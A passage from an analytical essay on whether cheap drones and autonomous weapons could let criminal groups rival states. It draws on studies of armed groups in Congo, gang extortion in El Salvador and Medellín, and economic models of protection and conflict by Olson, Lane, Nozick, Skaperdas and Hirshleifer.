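In 2010 William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, said that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally doesn't. A small drone is harder to trace than a missile but easier to trace than a virus. According to Ginn and Goodwin, investigators can sometimes learn from a recovered drone who made it and where it has flown, even if it is damaged, and registration laws give them more records to check. They often fail because the drone is too badly damaged or the data is missing. But the police can also go after the workshops and technicians that drone groups depend on, even if they haven't solved any attacks.

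Nobody seems to have published an arrest or conviction rate for criminal drone attacks. Known successes include arrests in Belgium over a plan to attack the prime minister with drones, and a Spanish operation against a network that made underwater drones for smuggling drugs. Neither case began with a drone attack that police had to solve, and failed investigations rarely make the news, so such cases don't show how often police catch drone attackers. The closest figure is NCITE's count for Mexico, where public information was enough to identify the responsible group in 38 percent of drone incidents, though identifying a group is still far from convicting a person.

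Attackers who strike repeatedly find it harder to stay hidden. If police have a 5 percent chance of tracing any one attack, a killer who strikes once will probably escape, but police have about a 64 percent chance of tracing at least one of a gang's 20 attacks (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the gang has claimed all 20, tracing one connects it to the rest, much as a single infiltration exposed nearly two years of LockBit's attacks. Payments can also expose a gang. Chainalysis could add up the ransomware gangs' income because cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, and a gang that takes cash has to send someone to collect it.

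Hiding is also worth little where the police rarely solve murders. In the earlier invented example, halving a 10 percent chance of getting caught saved a gang 15,000 per attack, but halving a 1 percent chance would save only 1,500.

A group that is already well known locally probably has the most to gain from untraceable weapons. If a shop burns a week after its owner stops paying the group, the neighbours will guess who did it, but prosecutors will have a suspect with a motive and no evidence connecting him to the fire. They could still charge him with extortion if the shopkeepers were willing to testify. If the shopkeepers are too frightened, prosecutors would need physical evidence to convict him, and an untraceable weapon leaves none that links him to the fire.

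## From threats to taxes and rules

A gang that wants to live off a street for years has to be feared, but it also has to find out who earns what, collect on time, punish only those who refuse to pay, and settle quarrels among those who do. An autonomous weapon can carry out a punishment, but people or other systems have to do the rest.

### Why a bandit might stay

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson explained why armed men might start to govern. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit controls one place and expects to keep it, so he gains when the people there produce more. He therefore takes only part of what they have and keeps other thieves away.

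Suppose, with invented numbers, that a village could grow crops worth 100 a year and that farmers plant in proportion to the share they expect to keep. At a tax of 20 percent, they grow crops worth 80 and the bandit gets 16. At 80 percent, they grow crops worth 20 and he gets 16 again. His best rate is 50 percent, which brings in 25. If passing thieves also took a fifth of every harvest, farmers would plant less and the most he could collect would fall to 16. Keeping the thieves out is therefore worth up to 9 a year to him.

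Once the farmers have planted a crop of 50, though, he could seize all of it. He would get 50 this year instead of 25, then nothing, because nobody would plant for him again. If p is the chance each year that he will still control the village the next year, taxing brings in, on average:

25 + 25p + 25p² + … = 25 / (1 − p)

Taxing beats the 50 he would get from plunder only if p, his chance of staying in control, is more than one half. With an 80 percent chance, taxing is worth 125. With a 40 percent chance, it is worth about 42, and he does better to plunder. Olson's argument holds only if the bandit has a long horizon and secure control, and even then the farmers in this village lose half their harvest every year.

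Events in the Democratic Republic of the Congo came close to testing these conditions. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, reports that by 2009 armed groups taxed, administered and protected a number of remote villages. An international military operation then made regular taxation permanently impossible for them. A later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, reports that the operation inadvertently encouraged the armed groups to plunder the people they had been taxing.

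Cheap weapons could have a similar effect. If a group's rivals can buy them too, its hold on a village becomes less certain, and it has more reason to take what it can now.

### Knowing who has money

A bandit who wants to take half the harvest has to know how big the harvest is. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) studied how armed groups in eastern Congo behaved depending on whether they could see what people produced. Ten surveyors spent a week in each village interviewing households and local experts, and reconstructed the year-by-year history of 239 villages and 411 mines from 1995.

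The comparison depends on two minerals, coltan and gold. A miner might dig 20 kilograms of coltan in a day, which porters carry out in sacks weighing up to 75 kilograms. In the same time he would find between a tenth of a gram and ten grams of gold, which he can hide in his clothes or swallow. In 2000, speculation about the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, pushed coltan's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe place to put their money. Congo produces too little gold to affect the world price, so the armed groups could hardly have caused that rise.

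When the coltan boom began in 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points. Armed groups also settled at the mines, blocked the roads out, taxed each load and provided security. They did this mainly near airstrips, because coltan leaves the region by plane. When the price of gold rose, they couldn't tax the output because miners could hide it, so they sold miners permits to work. They also settled in the villages where the miners' families spent the money, taxed the food markets and set up offices to collect the revenue.

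The effects were moderate. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of these activities at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33. The data also depend on people's memories of events up to two decades earlier, although villagers are more likely to remember who ruled them than the price of gold.

Cameras, drones and software that estimates incomes could make many kinds of wealth as visible as a sack of coltan. Criminals already use drones to watch people. In 2019, according to CSIS, smugglers used one to follow American border patrols and choose the best moment to slip past. A group with good enough surveillance could tax shopkeepers, farmers and perhaps even gold miners much more accurately than it can today.

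Gangs in El Salvador set extortion payments with little information. Brown, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *Market Structure and Extortion*, analysed 51,576 payments that a large wholesale distributor of consumer goods and medicines made to gangs between 2012 and 2019. The gangs rarely looked inside the trucks and estimated how much they could charge mostly from the shop receiving the delivery. When a delivery was worth twice as much, the payment was only about 3 percent higher. A gang that knew each shop's sales could charge the busy ones far more.

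But better surveillance might increase tax revenue without leading to more government. When the coltan price rose, armed groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they had been running in the villages where the miners' families lived. They could easily tax sacks of coltan at roadblocks, so they had less use for an administration. States also have an advantage over gangs because they can order banks and employers to hand over records that a gang would have to steal or guess.

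### Collecting every month

Regular tax collection can take a lot of staff. The NDC-R, an armed group that formed in eastern Congo in 2008, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in September 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, or about 16 taxpayers for every member. It held a census in each village, collected a monthly head tax, audited payers and used a tax token system much like the Belgian colonial state's. It also took 10 percent of businesses' turnover, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese government's.

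El Salvador's two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, needed less paperwork to extort businesses, partly because their victims kept some of the records. Before delivering in gang territory, a distributor's driver would stop to meet a gang representative and phone the company's security team, which confirmed the amount and recorded it. The average payment was about $8. The gangs didn't need untraceable weapons to collect this money. The company reported the payments to the attorney general's office, and the system still ran for at least seven years before the mass arrests that began in 2022.

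In March 2016 the gangs agreed to respect each other's territory and set up a 12-member committee to settle disputes about it. Murders fell by nearly half over the next three months. Brown and colleagues compared places where both gangs had been killing people with places where one gang already committed nearly all the gang murders, and where the pact should therefore have changed little. Extortion payments rose by 20 to 25 percent more in the places where the gangs had competed, and by about 35 percent more in the more developed ones. The gangs asked for more each time rather than collecting more often. Arrests for gang-related threats also rose, which suggests that the gangs had moved people from fighting each other to extortion.

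Customers also bore some of the cost. Wholesale costs rose by 12 percent for the shops nearest the payments, and pharmacies raised medicine prices by 8 percent. Hospital visits for chronic illnesses that people often control with medicine rose by 9 percent.

The payments alone seem too small to explain these price rises. An average trip delivered about $3,500 worth of goods, and a truck that paid extortion handed over about $16, so a 25% increase would add only $4. The gangs may also have raised what they charged shops and pharmacies directly, which the distributor's records would not include. But the pact did make control more secure, and the gangs used that security to take more, though more peacefully. This fits the part of Olson's argument about order better than the hope that a settled bandit will be moderate.

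Software could do much of this work by sending demands, negotiating by phone, keeping the accounts and flagging late payers. The savings matter most where each payment is tiny. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median payment to local gangs in Medellín, Colombia, was about $1 a week for residents and $2 for businesses, based on a survey of nearly 7,000 people and firms. A collector earning $140 a week, which is what the Jalisco cartel paid its lookouts in Mexico, would need 140 paying households to cover his wage. Automated collection would lower that number, and might make it worth taxing people whom gangs now leave alone because they have so little.

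Together with surveillance, this is the strongest reason to think that new technology could erode the state's monopoly on coercion. Drones that kill people do little to bring in steady revenue, but cheaper ways to find out what people have and collect a share of it would bring it in directly. The main obstacle is that digital payments leave a trail, as they did for the ransomware gangs. But a trail matters only where the police will follow it, and in El Salvador the authorities had the distributor's records for years.

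### Punishing the right people

An autonomous weapon could punish people who haven't paid, but it needs a correct list of them. Suppose the gang that taxes the hardware shop and 49 others keeps its accounts with software that is right about each shop 95 percent of the time. If 45 shops pay one month and 5 refuse, the software will on average list 4.75 refusers and 2.25 payers as not having paid. If the gang attacked every shop on the list, about a third of its victims would have paid.

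The share of shops on the list that had paid rises as the gang gets better at collecting. With 49 shops paying and 1 refusing, about 72 percent of the shops on the list would be ones that had paid (2.45 out of 3.4). A collector who knows the owner would ask her whether she had paid before anyone burned anything. A gang would need to have a person check each name or use software that makes fewer mistakes, because paying is worth much less to a shopkeeper who thinks she may be attacked anyway.

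Armed groups often prefer milder punishments. According to Brown and colleagues, gangs in El Salvador sometimes used violence or confiscated goods when a company didn't pay, but they generally preferred steady payments to extreme measures that would keep trucks away. In Medellín, about half of those surveyed expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay. The other half thought the gang would stop protecting them, a punishment that works only if the protection was worth having.

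### Why Medellín's gangs keep order

Medellín has about 350 street gangs, called *combos*. Nearly every poor or middle-income neighbourhood has one, usually with 15 to 40 paid members who mostly sell drugs. Many also stop fights, recover stolen goods, collect debts and punish thieves. One community leader told Blattman and colleagues that people who fight must pay the combo 100,000 to 500,000 pesos, whoever started it. A woman who steals her neighbour's plants has to return or replace them and pay a fine.

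In 31 percent of these neighbourhoods, residents said the combo responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did. They also found it easier to contact, probably because most city offices close in the evenings and on Colombia's many public holidays. Businesses that paid the combo gave it about 3 percent of their profits, compared with about 6 percent for city taxes. Among businesses, 27 percent thought the combo's fees were too high and 54 percent thought the city's taxes were, but 89 percent disapproved of the combo charging anything.

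The researchers interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, and several leaders said they governed less for the fees than to protect their drug profits. The police have fewer reasons to come to a quiet street, and leaders thought that well-treated residents would be less likely to inform on them. A murder or a gang war brings in specialised units that are hard to bribe or frighten. Killing people with drones would attract the police attention that gangs like these govern to avoid.

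If the leaders were right, more police nearby should make a combo govern more. Blattman and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of neighbouring blocks on opposite sides of borders created in 1987, when the city divided its 6 districts into 16. Police stations and dispute-resolution offices serve only their own district, so people on opposite sides of a new border were now different distances from the offices that served them. Over the next three decades, spending on the city's security department grew from about $2 a person to more than $50, and some blocks were closer to the expanded services than others.

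Blocks 400 metres closer to the state's offices had about 24 percent more combo governance in 2019. State services also seemed about 11 percent better there, but that difference could be due to chance. The combos' response was strongest in places likely to have profitable drug markets and almost absent in the least promising ones. No data exist on where the gangs were in 1987, so the findings rest on the assumption that the new borders didn't follow gang territories. The paired blocks were similar on 15 of the 17 characteristics the researchers checked.

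The leaders seem to have been wrong about loyalty. Residents of the blocks closer to the state saw the combo do more, but didn't trust it more or think it fairer. Those near the drug markets rated both the combo and the state lower.

The city also tried adding services without adding police. From 2018 to 2019 it chose 40 of 80 small areas at random and gave each its own full-time official, extra public meetings and quicker attention to complaints. These areas had about one official for every 9 blocks, instead of one for every 540. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *State-Building in the City*, found no effect on average after 20 months, and residents hardly noticed the extra staff. The state's legitimacy rose by about 10 percent, and reports of crime and disorder fell by 40 percent, in areas where the state had started out relatively strong. Where the combo had been stronger, the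 city delivered less of what it had promised and nothing improved.

The combos didn't seem to mind the officials but worried about the police, which may explain why they responded to the border reform and not to this programme. The difference could also come from time, since the border reform lasted three decades and the programme less than two years.

A language model could help gangs settle these quarrels by taking both neighbours' accounts, applying a rule and explaining its decision at any hour. It would have much more trouble finding out who took the plants. Combos know because their members grew up on the street and people talk to them. They can also enforce their decisions, for example by throwing a violent husband out of the neighbourhood. Some openly favour whoever hired them, and a gang could make its software just as biased. The software would save the gang some time, but residents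 would still have to decide whether to trust the gang.

### Taxing people who don't accept you

Weber thought that authority needs some interest in obeying, and armed groups differ greatly in how much they inspire this interest. Sánchez de la Sierra identified 615 episodes in which one armed group controlled a Congolese village. The groups included village self-defense militias, regional militias, outside groups with links to foreign ethnic groups, and national army soldiers who illegally taxed people for their own profit.

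| Who controlled the village | Share of episodes | Villagers saw it as legitimate | Years in which it ran a tax office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 75% | 47% |
| Regional militia | 19% | 20% | 68% |
| Outside group | 37% | 17% | 68% |
| Army soldiers | 26% | 69% | 16% |

The groups that villagers accepted least were the most likely to run a tax office. A group can therefore tax people regularly without winning them over, which weakens the argument that machines can't help create private rule because machines can't be liked. Outside groups would probably gain the most from automated surveillance and collection, because they get the least help from the people they tax.

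The groups that villagers accepted also treated them better. Outside groups carried out 60 percent of the 931 recorded attacks on villages. Sánchez de la Sierra also combined cattle purchases, weddings and the arrival of newcomers into a measure of household well-being. It rose by 0.24 standard deviations when a militia controlled a village and by 0.32 when soldiers did, but an outside group made no clear difference. Because stationary bandits may choose villages that are already getting richer, he also looked at what changed after a 2003 peace deal made several groups leave. He again found a benefit from militias and no reliable one from outsiders.

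About 93 percent of village militia members belonged to the same ethnic group as the village chief, a tie that would be hard to replace with a machine. But fewer than a fifth of the soldiers shared the chief's ethnicity, and villagers accepted them nearly as often, so shared ethnicity can't fully explain acceptance. Armed groups also tried to win acceptance. They ran propaganda campaigns in 41 percent of episodes and initiation rituals in 29 percent, and in 17 percent they hunted down spiritual leaders who opposed them. AI could make the propaganda cheaper. But Sánchez de la Sierra leaves open why some groups become legitimate, and there is little reason to think that the others failed for lack of propaganda.

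### An empty village pays no tax

The best-documented effect of criminal drones on civilians is that people leave their homes, as they did in Nuevo Caracol in Mexico and Catatumbo in Colombia. The journalist Ioan Grillo, quoted by CSIS, says attacks in Guerrero and Michoacán come at any time without warning. Villagers can't avoid the next attack by paying or obeying, so the attacks frighten them but are a poor means of coercion.

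A group that drives people out may lose very little income. If the 600 people who left Nuevo Caracol made up 150 households, and each paid the $1 a week typical in Medellín, they would bring in $7,800 a year, less than the roughly $11,700 that a single gunman in the Jalisco cartel cost. But a group that lives off a coltan mine needs the miners, so it has a reason to keep them there and protect them.

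Armed groups can also drive people out before ruling them. In Congo, the coltan boom brought a wave of attacks and then armed groups that stayed for years, so an empty village in Guerrero doesn't prove that drones are useless for private rule. If residents came back and began paying a group, that would suggest it had moved from driving people out to ruling them.

Some threats in Colombia already give people a way to stay safe. In June 2025 a rebel group using the name of the former guerrilla army FARC sent notices telling residents of Cauca and Valle del Cauca to keep away from military bases and police stations, because it was going to attack those sites with explosive drones. Someone who obeys can stay at home, go to work and pay whatever the group asks, but can't safely go to the police station to report the demand.

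## One protector or many

So far, the gang that taxes the hardware shop has had no competition. If weapons get cheaper, its rivals can buy them too, and so can people who have never belonged to a gang. One group might defeat the rest and become the town's only protector, or several might divide the town and mostly leave each other alone. Or nobody might be able to hold any part of it for long. In that case cheap weapons would weaken the state without replacing it with another ruler, because a group can't run a private coercive order unless it can keep its rivals out.

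### Why one protector might win

In *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (1958), the economic historian Frederic Lane treated governments as businesses that sell protection. He thought controlling violence was a "natural monopoly", a business that one firm can run more cheaply than several. Two armies in the same territory have to be ready to fight each other as well as bandits, so protection costs more.

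Tilly illustrates Lane's argument with a prince who spends 50 on enough force to hold off his enemies and keep his subjects in line. He collects 75 in taxes, and Lane called the remaining 25 "tribute". If a second prince threatens the territory and the first has to spend 70 to keep it, the first prince's tribute falls to 5, and his subjects are no safer than before.

Tilly objected that people who must pay or take the consequences are hardly customers. He also criticised Lane for not distinguishing the cost of being able to use violence from the cost of protecting anyone with it. Cheap weapons directly lower only the first cost.

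Lane thought the size of a natural monopoly changed with the art of war. In much of medieval Europe, a ruler gained little by governing more than one province. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly hold a single province unless its army was strong enough to conquer a kingdom. While new monopolies were forming, rulers competed and protection cost more. So even if autonomous weapons eventually favour one protector, there could be a violent period first. The weapons might favour a large protector, because it could spread the cost of its software over more strikes.

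The philosopher Robert Nozick gave another reason to expect a monopoly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined people without a state who pay private agencies to protect their rights. Suppose a client of one agency accuses a client of another of theft, and the agencies disagree. If they fight and the same agency keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to it. If each agency wins near its own base, clients move or switch agencies until a border forms. Evenly matched agencies may tire of fighting and set up a court that both obey. In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system of rules.

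Nozick thought protection differs from other products because its value depends on how strong rival protectors are. A town's second-best baker can still sell good bread, but a weaker protector does little to protect his customers from the clients of a stronger one. Each time a customer switches to the stronger protector, those who stay with the weaker one get less for their money.

This works only if people can see who wins. If agencies attacked each other with untraceable weapons, clients would see the damage but not know which agency was stronger, so they would have less reason to switch.

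### Doubts about the single protector

The economist David Friedman thinks many agencies could coexist, because fighting is expensive and they would rather sign contracts with each other. A post on the economics website Econlib quotes his guess that the number would be "nearer 10,000 than 3". The post also raises the obvious objection that states emerged and have lasted for thousands of years. It answers that early communities were too small to support more than one protector, which then became a government. On that view, a large modern city might support several.

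Evidence from private security firms seems to favour Friedman. *Do Economies of Scale Exist in Private Protection?* reports that these firms get larger and fewer as regulation gets stricter, whereas Nozick's argument suggests they should be largest where nobody regulates them. But these firms compete under a state's supervision. In *Proprietary Public Finance* (2011), the economist Stergios Skaperdas points out that a customer can hire Brinks, a security company, without fearing extortion because she can sue it. Firms that answered to no court might behave very differently.

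*Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, 2009) tested part of Nozick's argument in a laboratory. Six people each received between 19 and 29 units that earned money every second. They could convert some of these into units of attack or defence, which earned nothing. An attacker with 6 units of attack had a 6 in 8 chance of stealing from someone with 2 units of defence. In some sessions, participants could also form groups to share defences and lend each other units of attack.

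Groups didn't make people more cooperative, and may have made the conflict worse. The experiment is only weak evidence about real protectors, since the participants played for about 40 minutes and had little time to build reputations. But it suggests that people who band together for defence may also use their combined strength to attack.

### Farmers and bandits

Nozick mostly assumed that agencies act in good faith. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, assume that anyone will rob if it pays. They begin with a countryside that has no protector at all. Each farmer has one unit of effort to divide between farming and guarding the crop. A farmer who spends x on guarding grows 1 − x and keeps a share p(x) of it, and so ends up with:

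p(x) × (1 − x)

In the simplest case, p(x) = x, so a farmer who spends a quarter of her effort on guarding keeps a quarter of the crop. She ends up with 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, and she gets the same if she spends three quarters. She does best by spending half, which leaves her with 0.25, while bandits take the other 0.25.

People switch to whichever of farming and banditry earns more until both earn 0.25, which happens when there is one bandit for every farmer. Out of 1,000 people who could have grown 1,000 units, 500 farm and each grows half a unit, so total output is 250. Of the 750 units lost, 500 are lost because half the people don't farm, and 250 because farmers stand guard.

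Real people don't all turn to robbery as soon as it pays, so these numbers are too gloomy as a forecast. They are more useful for showing what happens when defence gets harder. The table below is an illustration that uses Konrad and Skaperdas's formulas with different assumptions about defence:

| Share of the crop that x protects | Effort spent on guarding | Share kept | Farmers per 1,000 people | Total output |
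|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x (defence is easy) | 1/3 | 58% | 577 | 385 |
| x | 1/2 | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| x² (defence is hard) | 2/3 | 44% | 444 | 148 |

With p(x) = x², a farmer who spends half her effort on guarding saves only a quarter of her crop. Her best choice is to spend two thirds, but she still loses more than half of it. More people become bandits, and output falls to 4/27 of its potential, or about 15 percent. If cheap weapons make defence harder in this way, people will spend more effort on guarding and still lose more.

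A district under constant predation might look quiet because its people have stopped producing anything worth taking. In *Organizing Violence*, Bates, Greif and Singh (2001) model people who can farm, fight or work less, and conclude that a society without a state may have to stay poor to remain peaceful, since people with little to steal don't attract raiders. In thirteenth-century England, by contrast, growing demand for wool made land more valuable, and landowners gathered armed followers to seize and defend it.

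### One lord or four

A lord can do better than farmers who each guard their own crop. In Skaperdas's version of the model, one guard for every four farmers, together with the farmers' own efforts, keeps out every bandit. Farmers still spend half their effort on guarding because they now have to protect the crop from the lord. No court can hold him to a promise of low taxes, so he takes as much as he can. Each farmer keeps 0.25, as before, and the lord takes the whole gain.

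Other people then want to be lords. They don't attract farmers by offering lower taxes, because the farmers can't leave and wouldn't believe them. They compete by hiring soldiers and taking each other's land. The next table works out Skaperdas's formulas for 1,000 people, assuming that each lord's share of the land equals his share of the soldiers:

| Lords | Farmers | Guards | Soldiers | Bandits | Total output | Lords' profit | Left for everyone else |
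|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| One | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| Two | 571 | 143 | 286 | 0 | 286 | 36 | 250 |
| Four | 500 | 125 | 375 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

With four lords, there are no bandits, but soldiers and guards have taken their place, and output is no higher than with no protection at all. Konrad and Skaperdas call this a "tragedy of coercion". Competition between the lords, which would normally benefit customers, uses up everything that organised protection saves.

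A single lord could also leave people worse off than bandits did. If he is better than bandits at taking crops, so that farmers can protect only x² of their crop from him, they spend two thirds of their effort resisting him. Output falls from 400 to 300, and everyone else's income falls from 250 to 148. The lord's profit rises only from 150 to about 152. Surveillance that shows a gang exactly what each shopkeeper earns could put the gang in this position.

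El Salvador's gangs only partly fit this model. They collected more money after their 2016 pact, as one would expect when competitors make peace, but they did it by charging businesses more. In the model, ordinary people are no worse off under one lord than under several.

Konrad and Skaperdas found that people would be best off in small communities that protected themselves, but they found no conditions under which such communities survived alongside lords. Each member is tempted to leave the guarding to others, which keeps communities small, and a small community has to spend too much per person on defence against its neighbours. Skaperdas suggests that unusually productive communities, such as the city-states of late medieval Italy, might be an exception.

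Several protectors can also agree to stop fighting. The clans of late medieval Genoa fought each other for decades, then jointly hired an outsider, the *podestà*, each year to keep order. They gave him too little power to side with one clan against the rest. Skaperdas says the arrangement seems to have worked for several decades.

But he doubts that rulers will usually keep the peace just because they expect to deal with each other for years. A lord who wins a war keeps the extra land and taxes, so the more he cares about the future, the more he may want to fight now. The long horizon that gave Olson's stationary bandit a reason to treat his farmers better can also give him a reason to attack his neighbours.

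### When a small lead settles the fight

Whether several armed groups can coexist depends partly on how much a small advantage is worth. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this with a formula in which A and B are the forces on each side:

A's chance of winning = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive superior force is. The stronger side wins only a little more often than the weaker one when m is low, and nearly always when m is high. The formula can also give each side's share of a disputed territory or income, and Skaperdas uses it this way to divide land among the lords in his model.

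Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, used "anarchy" to mean people seizing and defending resources with no authority above them. He argued that anarchy can be a stable order only if decisiveness is low enough that additional fighting has diminishing returns, and people earn enough to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into either a hierarchy or a formless state he called "amorphy".

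An invented example shows why decisiveness matters so much. Two gangs, the Reds with 120 fighters and the Blues with 100, split a town's protection money according to the formula. Each spends the same fraction of its income on the next year's fighters.

| Power m | Chance of winning with twice the force | Reds' advantage now | Reds' advantage after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |
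| 1 | 67% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |

When m is below 1, the weaker gang catches up, and the town keeps two protectors. When m is above 1, the Reds' small lead grows every year until the Blues are too weak to matter. High decisiveness therefore favours a single protector in this example. Skaperdas similarly found that, if it costs nothing to become a lord, the countryside supports seven lords when the power is 7/8 but only four when it is 1.

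Real gangs don't act as a single person. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) found that Hirshleifer's anarchy breaks down at a power above 1, then allowed for members who would rather leave the fighting to others. Anarchy then survived at higher powers too, though it became easier to upset, perhaps because groups whose members hold back can't fully exploit a lead. Groups with autonomous weapons wouldn't have to rely on their members' willingness to fight, so the weapons might remove this source of stability.

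### What cheap, accurate attack would change

Accurate weapons could make fights more decisive. A gang with slightly better surveillance might find its rival's leaders and stores first and destroy them before the rival could respond. It would then take over the whole town, and people would again have one protector.

Cheap weapons could also make fights less decisive. If ten drones are enough to make a street unlivable, a gang with a hundred has little advantage over a gang with ten. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* (2026) reports that the Jalisco cartel flew an off-the-shelf drone with a crude explosive into the state prosecutor's heavily protected compound in Tijuana in October 2025. Nobody died, but the attack showed that strong defences may not keep out a cheap weapon. Small groups that can attack each other this way might all survive, but none could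 promise its customers safety.

The formula also leaves out the damage that fighting does. Brookings reports that the Jalisco cartel bombed rural parts of Michoacán because its enemies there, Carteles Unidos, had close ties to local people. It drove out tens of thousands of those people rather than trying to win them over. Fighting like this violates Hirshleifer's other condition however decisive the weapons are, because people who have fled can't farm or run a shop.

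Cheaper weapons may not keep favouring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software. In both, when the two sides invest more, the attacker benefits at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. For example, a few guards leave gaps in a border that extra attackers can exploit, but once guards cover the whole border, extra attackers find no gaps. Criminal groups could be at the early stage now, with many cheap drones and hardly any defences. If so, their clients might be safer once drones and defences were both common.

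The choice of formula also matters. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares the version above, where the odds depend on the ratio of the two forces, with one where they depend on the difference. A gang with 12 fighters against 10 has the same odds as one with 120 against 100 in the ratio version, but lower odds in the difference version. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses the difference version and finds that it can produce peace, submission, insurgency or war. In that analysis, better weapons are an important cause of conflict and less often help to end it.

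There seem to be no estimates of the power m for fights between criminal groups, with or without drones. Without one, we can use the formulas to work out what to look for, but not to predict how many protectors a town will end up with. If cheap attack mainly makes fights more decisive, large groups should start to absorb small ones. If it mainly makes them less decisive, large groups should find it harder to drive small ones out of their territory.

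### Guarding fifty shops

A protector has to guard every client, but a rival can choose which one to attack. Cheap drones make this long-standing disadvantage matter more, because locked doors and street guards do little to stop them.

CSIS identifies the man photographed with the $100,000 jammer as a member of the Mayito Flaco faction of the Sinaloa Cartel, and doubts that such equipment is very sophisticated. DroneXL's *Cartels Deploy FPV Drones, Anti-UAS Systems* (2025) reports that members of the Jalisco cartel have carried $20,000 anti-drone guns. Both groups appear to have bought this equipment to protect themselves, and there is no sign that either has used it to protect shopkeepers.

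Suppose, though, the gang that taxes the hardware shop wanted to. It collects $120,000 a year from 50 shops. If one $20,000 gun could cover 10 shops and lasted four years, the gang would need five guns, at $25,000 a year. Operating them day and night would take three people per gun, who would cost about $109,000 a year at the $140 a week that the Jalisco cartel paid its lookouts. The total would be about $134,000 a year, more than the gang collects.

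The gang could still sell protection. Defence costs less than $2,700 a shop, and the owner of the hardware shop, who faced a 10 percent risk of a $200,000 fire, would pay far more than that for guns that worked. Defences that found and stopped drones by themselves would also save the gang most of the $109,000 in wages, so autonomy could make both attack and defence cheaper.

The finances are much worse in a poor village, where 150 households paying Medellín's typical fee wouldn't cover the cost of one gun and one lookout. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Florida International University (FIU) reports that Colombia spent $25 million on anti-drone systems to protect military bases, and that effective defences are too expensive to spread across large rural areas. FIU's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Policies and Efforts* puts the cost of Colombia's planned national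 anti-drone shield at $1.7 billion.

An anti-drone gun that covers ten shops also protects an owner who hasn't paid. A Sicilian mafioso could leave one estate unguarded and let thieves go there, but a gang with such a gun can't easily leave out one shop in the middle of a street, so it would have to threaten the owner directly. Lane noted that protectors have seldom punished people who refused to pay simply by leaving them exposed to others. So even a gang that supplied real defence would probably collect payment by extortion, and it would need to control the whole street.

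### Protection by revenge

A gang can also protect the shop without guarding it, by promising to retaliate against anyone who attacks it. This costs less than guarding because the gang spends almost nothing until someone attacks, and cheap weapons also lower the cost of retaliating.

Suppose a rival would gain 10,000 by burning the hardware shop, and the gang could do 60,000 of damage in return. The rival will hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the gang will find out who did it and respond. If the rival uses a weapon that cuts this chance to 5 percent, the gang would have to threaten 200,000 of damage to deter it. Revenge therefore depends on identifying the attacker much more than guarding does, since a guard can stop an attacker without knowing who he is.

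Revenge can also go on indefinitely. Nozick pointed out that people tend to punish wrongs against themselves too harshly, and that neither side in a feud can be sure the other considers it finished. A protector who retaliates against the wrong gang starts a new feud, in which his customers are the easiest targets.

Knowing who the enemy is doesn't guarantee peace either. ACLED's *How the Sinaloa Cartel rift is redrawing Mexico's criminal map* (2025) describes how the cartel's two main factions passed to relatives of its founding members after a series of arrests, the latest in July 2024. That September the factions, once part of a single dominant organisation, went to war. Each knew who the other was and could retaliate, but that didn't stop the fighting. Latin Times reports more than 500 deaths in Sinaloa state in the first 100 days, with homicides reported on all but two of them.

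Revenge works best against a rival with a street, a mine or a family to lose. Brookings expects drones and automation to put many cartel gunmen and lookouts out of work, and asks whether they will become roving bandits. Roving bandits would be very hard for a protector to deter, because they would have no territory to attack.

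## How earlier weapons strengthened or weakened rulers

Formulas can't settle whether cheap, accurate weapons would produce one strong ruler or many weak ones, but earlier changes in weapons offer some evidence. Some writers think the cost of the main weapon decided who ended up in charge, though the record from castles to dynamite supports this less well than it first appears to. If they are right, cheap autonomous weapons should weaken states.

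### Orwell's rule

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He thought tanks, battleships and bombers favoured tyrants, while longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades favoured ordinary people. He credited the musket with making the American and French revolutions possible.

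George Orwell expected two or three giant states to divide the world because the atomic bomb was expensive. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have either brought back barbarism or ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. Blum and Torres now fear something similar from drones.

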